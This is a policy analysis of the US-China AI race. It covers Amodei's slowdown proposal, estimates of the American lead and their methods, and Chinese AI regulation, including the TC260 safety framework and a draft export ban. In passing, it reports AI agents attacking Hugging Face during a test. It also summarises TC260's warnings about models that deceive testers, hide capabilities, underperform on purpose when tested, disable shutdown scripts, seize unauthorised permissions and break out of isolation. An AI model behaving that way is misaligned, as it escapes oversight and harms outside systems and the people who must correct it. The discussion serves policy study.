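Amodei writes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Estimates of the American lead range from about four to nine months. ChinaTalk reaches nine by adding two months to an average of seven, because American companies often keep finished models in-house for some time.

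The table shows who would be ahead, and by how much, if American companies delayed their progress by one or two years and Chinese companies kept their present pace. The 13 months in the fourth row are the lead the Institute for Progress would expect if distillation stopped. The 24 months in the last row are the upper end of a goal Anthropic has set for the United States.

| American lead at the start | After a one-year slowdown | After a two-year slowdown |
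|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China by 8 months | China by 20 months |
| 7 months | China by 5 months | China by 17 months |
| 9 months | China by 3 months | China by 15 months |
| 13 months | US by 1 month | China by 11 months |
| 24 months | US by 12 months | Level |

A gentler slowdown over a longer period gains no more time for safety work. If American companies had a seven-month lead and worked at half speed, they would use it up in fourteen months. They would make seven months of ordinary progress in that time, so they would gain seven months for safety work, the same as their lead.

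With today's lead, the democracies can't delay by even one year on their own without falling behind China. They can accept a shorter delay, widen the lead first, or persuade China to slow down as well.

Anthropic argued for a wider lead in a May 2026 paper, writing that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted against distillation and the evasion of export controls. That is about the same as Amodei's year or two, but a country that used its whole lead for a slowdown would have no lead when the slowdown ended.

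Widening the lead also takes time. Even if Chinese progress stopped, a seven-month lead would take five months to grow to twelve. If the restrictions slowed Chinese companies by half, the same growth would take ten months, and if they slowed them by a fifth, just over two years. Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents within six to twelve months. Unless the restrictions work very quickly, the wider lead would come too late for that danger. His plan therefore depends heavily on its third step, coordination with China, which he expects to be difficult.

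The calculation would look better for Amodei if Chinese companies slowed down whenever American ones did. ChinaTalk argues that they would to some extent. Chinese companies distil American models, and they can also copy proven methods and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to draw on. Suppose Chinese companies lose half a month of progress for every month American companies give up. A one-year slowdown would then shrink the American lead by six months instead of twelve, and a seven-month lead would be just enough. Nobody knows whether half is right, but the true figure is unlikely to be zero.

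ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. If the United States limited how much computing power companies could use, or how much they could automate research with AI, it would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. By the rough rule above, American companies would fall back by about three months if they gave up half of their computing power. If they instead waited longer to release new models to the public, the real lead might stay the same or even grow, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

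Delaying a release is much less useful for safety, however, because the company keeps building stronger models in the meantime. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them.

### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, raised a different objection in December 2026. When Qian visited Washington, several people said the United States needed stricter export controls to extend its lead enough to feel comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that, in practice, a bigger lead always seems to be better, so the time to slow down never comes.

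Comparisons of models have consistently put China months behind, but Qian argues that people who fear losing the race can stay afraid whatever the measured lead, because they point to other Chinese advantages. One is electricity, of which China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two thirds of it, and a company without advanced chips can't use the rest to build a better model. Another is talent. Well-known researchers have returned to China from America, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A third is data, but Chinese and American companies train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian doubts that any of these advantages would change who leads during a slowdown.

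The best reply is to name a target lead, in months, and commit to it. Anthropic has given a goal of 12 to 24 months, and ChinaTalk's estimates make it possible to calculate, very roughly, how much of the lead a given slowdown would use up. Congress could pass a law that limits development once independent tests put the lead at twelve months, or on a fixed date if that comes first. The fixed date would matter most, because people who don't want to slow down can always dispute the tests.

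In November, without waiting for a larger lead, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole task of improving itself. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. This is a good answer to the charge that he will never find the lead sufficient, but it does not answer the same charge against the American government, because a president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins has no obvious reason to give up any of the lead, whatever its size.

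### Whether denial discourages cooperation

If Amodei's plan needs Chinese cooperation, the restrictions could undermine it by making cooperation less likely. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan comes close to asking for that, since China would coordinate on safety while the democracies kept their lead as large as possible. Salib proposes using the restrictions as leverage, by threatening to hold back Chinese AI unless China agrees that both sides will slow down. This works only if the United States is willing to ease the restrictions in return. If it intends to keep export controls whatever China does, it has much less to offer.

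The restrictions may also make the danger seem less urgent in China. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect AI to start improving itself rapidly any time soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. The companies want to speed up and close the gap, and see little reason to slow down for a crisis they consider remote. Chan does find some shared ground in the fear of cyberattacks and of systems that run out of control.

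Distrust is another obstacle. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Amodei's language has probably not helped. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the letter's author admits that the study did not look at political leaders.

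Some of the engineers who would have to apply a shared framework are also hostile. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and most of the online comments supported him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. One post and its comments are weak evidence of what the company would decide, but Liu would probably not welcome a safety method from Anthropic.

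Bauschard raises the most serious possibility, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed American companies were about to build human-level AI. He cites a 2025 report that warned of this, by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy. A larger expected American lead would give Beijing a stronger reason to act before the lead became permanent.

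Anthropic expects the opposite, that a larger lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The evidence so far does not strongly support either side. The two governments agreed on their incident hotline while the chip controls were in force, so withholding chips does not rule out all cooperation. But a slowdown, unlike a hotline, would require both countries to give up some capability, and China would have to accept it while behind and still under American restrictions.

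## The Chinese case for national rules and open models

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media rejected the plan. China Daily called his proposal and similar ones from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks outsiders misread such reactions. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

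The Chinese alternative is roughly that each state should regulate AI by law, as China already does, and that developers should release open models, which spread the benefits and let outsiders inspect them. In this view, closed American models are themselves a danger, and common rules should come from bodies that include all states, above all the United Nations, and not from a few companies in one country.

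### The argument in official terms

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that authorities should watch both the risks within the technology and those that arise from it, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA carried another version of the article). Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that he also wanted "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI's development.

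Xi's wording is close to Amodei's concerns, but the two draw different conclusions. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as a powerful technology that a state can govern with standards, regulation and oversight, so they see less need to stop and wait. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters that experts in both countries largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

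In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure. Both models are good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that use it for defence. A Chinese power company can't use it to check its own systems but has to plan for an opponent with access to it. To Beijing, access limits that an American would call a safeguard can therefore look like a military advantage.

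Open models partly address this worry because defenders anywhere can run them. Hugging Face, for example, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Open models also benefit people who could not train a model themselves. A university in Nairobi can download one, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it even if relations with the developer's country worsen. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium.

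The argument from inspection is weaker when the danger is severe. Someone with the weights can test a model for months without risking an account ban, and can retrain it to see whether dangerous knowledge comes back. But unless the developer gives testers early access, they can start only after the weights are public, when any serious flaw is already in circulation.

Chinese experts acknowledge that both closed and open models have drawbacks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, a standards committee that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), criticises closed models because the company alone designs their protections, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users can't adjust. It warns that users can remove or weaken the protections of open models, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also lists foreign export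 controls, which Amodei proposes as a safety measure, among the safety risks of AI, since they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services.

### What the law requires

China has no general AI law. For now, its AI rules are spread over separate measures. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed a general law, and a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research on broader legislation was speeding up. But that spring, two articles in state media argued that a single law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

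The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce illegal content. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt developers who don't offer any. DeepSeek therefore has to register its public chatbot in China, but these measures don't require it to register the model weights that programmers abroad download.

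Ethics reviews start earlier, at the research stage. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final rules requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An organisation can use a service centre for a review, but the same centre may not do both reviews of one project. A draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped those words, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

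Such a committee could in principle stop a dangerous model before the developer releases its weights, but much depends on what the members look for and whether they can resist pressure from their employer to launch on schedule. When the rules came out, two government-affiliated institutes were still planning standards for assessing ethical risks and for the skills reviewers need.

Since 2025, a third set of rules has required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure either. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents of summer 2026 even though they had little legal reason to. If an agent from a Chinese company escaped from a test and broke into a Brazilian hospital, the company could comply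 fully with Chinese law and the hospital might never learn who had attacked it.

The state also influences what companies publish about flaws in other people's software. Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already known. It later took the list down and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concludes that even companies that want to disclose vulnerabilities need the government's permission.

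In May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The three bodies asked developers to improve at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse describes in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) as the first of its kind in the world.

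The table shows how far each instrument reaches. The last column matters most to other countries.

| Instrument | Legal force in late 2026 | Effect on weights published abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | None, unless the company also runs a public service in China, and then only on that service |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Binding | Indirect, through review of the project in China |
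| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Little, because a developer rarely sees what happens to a downloaded copy |
| Agent guidelines (2026) | Guidance, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Indirect, through the way the developer builds the agent |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Advice only |
| Export catalogue (October 2026) | Draft, with a registration duty already in force | Potentially direct |

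### Loss of control in three versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official Chinese thinking about severe risks has changed. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. It is a national guide, whereas the American frameworks are policies of individual companies.

Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2025, version 2.0 added that such behaviour might follow a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) notes that the new version also made preventing loss of control a governing principle and introduced principles for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer found the warnings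 about weapons knowledge and the misuse of open models in this version.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, with research institutes and companies among its contributors, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). According to its preface, AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and people should watch whether humans will lose the ability to predict and control its speed and direction. The new version calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. Its principle "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, much as Xi did in July.

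The most striking change in version 3.0 is that it lists dangerous behaviour among the defects models already have. TC260 warns that a model may seize permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and of others that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. This last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face, although TC260 names no company.

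The remedies are mostly about agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) compares these remedies to personnel management. Under the framework, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person approves risky actions, and when the organisation retires the agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and clears any processes still running. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills could read invoices and prepare transfers, but an employee would have to approve a large payment, and the agent would have no access to the payroll.

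This works well for an organisation that controls the agent, but it does much less about someone who downloads a model to attack others, since that person will not ask anyone for approval. TC260 also recommends five risk grades based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and the scale on which it operates, whereas Western companies usually base their thresholds on dangerous abilities alone. A powerful model that nobody has deployed yet may therefore matter more under a Western framework.

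Version 3.0 is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use when overseeing products. That gives Chinese companies some incentive to follow it, because they have good reason to maintain good relations with regulators. TC260 also drafts national standards, and in March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so its advice could later become mandatory.

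Testing has moved more slowly than the texts. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. The first results were for agents on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

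Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University find that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track how they spread. They propose a permanent centre that would sort models by ability and by how widely they could circulate, with the strictest controls for highly capable models that malicious users could obtain. In their view, regulating open models was not yet urgent in early 2026, but a jump in capability could quickly make it so.

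### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that could control the release of model weights much more directly. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Exports of 14 of the 40 would be banned, and exports of the other 26 would need a licence.

The ban would cover AI for generating and modifying malicious code, according to Expansión's *China busca limitar la exportación de tecnologías de IA* (2026). Ding and Anderson say it would target tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military objectives. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* also lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and agents designed for national defence.

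The ban's effect depends on whether it covers only software built for attacks or also general models that happen to be good at them. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a bank's software can usually also help someone exploit it. A narrow ban would leave most open models alone, but a broad one could stop Chinese companies from publishing their best programming models. Companies seem to be taking the possibility of a broad ban seriously. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive abilities since the proposal, although they may also have had other reasons.

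A separate clause would require a licence for the core technology of leading models, including their weights. In ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), meeting any one of three conditions is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that by October.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did at that time, among them Kimi K3.
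- The model is "world-leading", which means that it ranks among the global top ten in public evaluations.

The ranking can concern overall performance, a special ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. If DeepSeek built a successor to V4.1-Flash of the same size, the model would have 552 billion parameters, little more than a quarter of the number that triggers a licence. But DeepSeek would still need a licence if the model ranked tenth in the world for volume of use. Oddly, a model could also need a licence because it ranks among the safest in the world.

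Accounts of the draft differ on the role of training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the licence requirement as applying to models trained on "important data", a condition that would make the requirement much narrower. ChinaTalk does not mention this condition, and KSL presents training on sensitive data as a reason for a full ban.

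Open models would face lighter rules. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports of open-source AI could receive automatic licences, through which the government would learn of a release without stopping it. Running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, though a company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence for that too.

The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk reads the rules on leading models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and sees the cyber rules as closer to state security. Either motive can lead a government to refuse exports. But a government that wants to protect trade secrets may let a dangerous model circulate inside China, and may see no reason to restrict one whose methods are already public.

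The public had a month to comment, and in mid-November the proposal was still a draft. Chinese regulators have changed other drafts. The April ethics rules became stricter in their final form, while the rules on AI companions became looser, for example by no longer requiring a human to take over when a user seems suicidal. But one part of the export announcement took effect at once. Until the new catalogue is final, anyone who exports a listed technology must register first, and the form has a question about exports without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

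### A world organisation for AI

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" and that the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The United States rejects that role for the UN. When the UN appointed a scientific panel on AI in February, with two Chinese experts among its 40 members, the American government called it "a significant overreach".

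China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Shanghai is the likely seat. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs' commentary on version 2.0, predicts that the organization will represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN, while the CAC keeps control of the rules at home. Version 3.0 mentions the organization as a platform for aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards.

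Those are useful tasks, and many countries that use Chinese models have had no say in how those models are tested. But checking whether companies follow common standards would require somebody to examine models before release, and China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies like those Anthropic supports. An organisation of China and its allies would also lack the American companies that build the strongest models, much as Amodei's coalition of democracies would lack Chinese companies.

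The Chinese position is closer to the case for sharing than the quarrel over Amodei suggests. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already called for "best practices shared worldwide", and Zhou Bowen wants countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Chinese officials object mainly to rules that American companies write and others are expected to adopt. They would find it easier to accept a test that engineers from both countries designed together than a translation of Anthropic's policy.

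### Political control and severe risks

Critics argue that Chinese AI rules protect the Communist Party first and the public second. Chen's September article supports this criticism. According to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report, he ranked political security first among six risks from AI and warned that hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. Version 3.0 also covers threats to ideological security, and OhmyNews concludes that China sees AI risk as technology escaping the order of state and society. A model can pass a content check and still be dangerous, as with the Chinese benchmark for hazardous chemicals.

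The newer documents show that Chinese regulators are no longer concerned only with political control. TC260 describes models that cheat in tests or resist being shut down, a concern that censorship does not explain. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that models that escape their test environment and attack real systems call for particular vigilance. Regulators could also use the censorship system for safety. They can already keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a content check, and they could add a check for help with biological weapons.

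So far, though, the legally binding duties mostly cover content, procedure and reporting to the state, while only voluntary guidance and drafts address severe risks in detail. This could change if the mandatory agent standard sets tests that a model can fail, or if an export ban covers general models with strong attack abilities.

Political priorities would matter most after an accident. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could lead Beijing to oppose open-weight releases. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects it would then stop releasing models openly and not share what had happened. Other countries would not get the next model, but they would still have copies of the old one and might not know what had gone wrong with it.

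## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The case for sharing frameworks assumes that Chinese models gain dangerous abilities within months of American ones, and Amodei's plan lets democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. Both depend on the size of the gap, but estimates vary widely depending on the measure. For Moonshot's Kimi K3 alone, one analyst calculated gaps from about six weeks to eleven months.

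### How CAISI turns test results into months

The US government has explained its estimate in the most detail. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from educational testing, where statisticians use a large table of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

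The chance p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model solves the task half the time. The further the difficulty exceeds the ability, the closer its chance of success gets to zero. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

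Two models are easier to compare using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula gives a model's odds on a task as e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales its scores so that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds.

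V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 90 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it almost 60 percent of the time. But if V4 Pro already solves it 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can add only about 9 percentage points, so the two models would look nearly equal on a test full of easy tasks.

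CAISI converts the score gap into months by plotting the scores against release dates. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a trend line to each country's strongest models and finds that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly the same eight months.

The result depends on which American model is used for comparison. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, less than three months older than V4 Pro, scored 999 points, a difference of 199 points, or threefold odds.

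### What the choice of tests does to the result

The table shows how the two models did on the nine benchmarks of CAISI's evaluation.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78% | 44% |
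| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

V4 Pro keeps up in mathematics but falls far behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each of the five fields the same weight, so a benchmark that is alone in its field counts for a fifth of the result. Together, these three tests make up half of it. V4 Pro trails by 20 percentage points under this weighting, compared with 14 on a plain average of all nine benchmarks.

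A single score also describes V4 Pro poorly. V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on the PUMaC mathematics contest, which would be very unlikely if GPT-5.5 had twelve times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task.

In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling further ahead, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, showed a roughly constant gap at the time.

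CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, not by their results. That rules out running many tests and publishing only the ones that suit it. But CAISI could still have picked tests on which it expected Chinese models to do badly. It had some idea of their weaknesses, because in December 2025 it had published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. On Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, that model scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent, although Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5 in one mathematics contest.

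There are also good reasons for CAISI's choices. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and outsiders have seen little of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used, so developers could not easily have trained for either. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. Epoch's index, which uses different benchmarks, also points to an eight-month gap. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, released in preview in April 2026, scored 150.2 on it, almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

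### Months, points and percentages

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, Epoch measures how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model to date, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averages seven months and has ranged from four to 14. It was longest in the spring of 2024, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until that May. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

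In another comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four months between January and late May 2026. The strongest open-weight models in its data were Chinese, so this is nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. The estimate is lower in large part because Epoch uses a more generous rule for catching up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap would be six months.

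Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In April 2026 it scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere between 148 and 159, so it may well count as having caught up under the generous rule.

In March 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A percentage of an Arena rating means very little, because it depends on where the rating scale starts. If the leader has 1,500 points, its lead is about 40 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that it wins about 56 of 100 comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the leader would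 still win 56 of 100, but its lead would shrink to 1.6 percent. Visitors also tend to ask everyday questions, which a somewhat weaker model can answer just as well.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on Artificial Analysis's 0-to-100 index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Ahmed writes that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

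Epoch's most recent comparison covers only cyber ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Ahmed seems to describe the same comparison as one of general intelligence, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the American model. That would be a mistake, since a model can be closer to the frontier in mathematics than in hacking.

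| Measure | Date | What it compares | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Months | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, by country | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model | Months | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model | Months | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
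| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American model on Arena | Percent of the rating | 2.7 |
| Artificial Analysis, as reported by Ahmed | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points | 65 against 47 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Barry | Second half of 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber only | Months | 6 to 7 |

### Public tests and developers' own figures

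According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro performs about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. By CAISI's figures, it performs as well as a model that was eight months old. Both sets of figures can be accurate because they come from different tests.

Developers can train for public benchmarks without cheating. If a benchmark consists of repairing software bugs, a company can have its model practise on thousands of similar bugs, and the model's score will rise faster than its other abilities. Withheld tests are harder to prepare for in this way. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks its four-month figure may understate the gap for this reason.

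Moonshot published results from 35 benchmarks when it launched Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or demanding mathematics. When Epoch tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

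In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark also suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the benchmarks and made it worse at unfamiliar tasks as a result. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the FrontierMath result fits his suspicion.

The individual scores that Chinese companies publish seem fairly accurate. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives two scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a programming test. Moonshot reported 65.7 percent, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2 percent. CAISI's check of GPQA-Diamond also roughly matched the developer's score. The tests that a company leaves out are a bigger concern.

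Estimates of the gap can differ even between two independent indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind. On the ECI, early results put the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short programming tasks, which Chinese models are good at, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, while the ECI gives more credit for hard tasks. The Artificial Analysis index may be more useful for choosing a model for office work, but the ECI is probably the better guide to severe risks, because the worst misuse would take abilities that few models have.

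### Unreleased models and the time to catch up

Release dates understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the company did not announce it until 7 April. Measuring the lead from the announcement misses six weeks, assuming the employees had the same version. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public test results, which can exclude a company's strongest model.

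Chinese companies presumably also use new models in-house before releasing them. Correcting the estimates therefore requires knowing how much longer American companies wait, which nobody outside the companies knows. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the American companies' wait.

All the estimates in months so far measure the age of the American model that a Chinese one now equals. A government that has just learned of a dangerous ability in an American model needs to know how long it will be until a Chinese model has the same ability. The two figures are equal only if both countries progress steadily and at the same speed.

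Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of the gap differed a good deal in the summer of 2026, because Mythos Preview had been a large advance. Looking back, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. Looking ahead, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models on the ECI and estimated that one would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of about nine to 14 months given uncertainty in the trend. Moonshot's and Z.ai's own trends were steeper and pointed to late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement.

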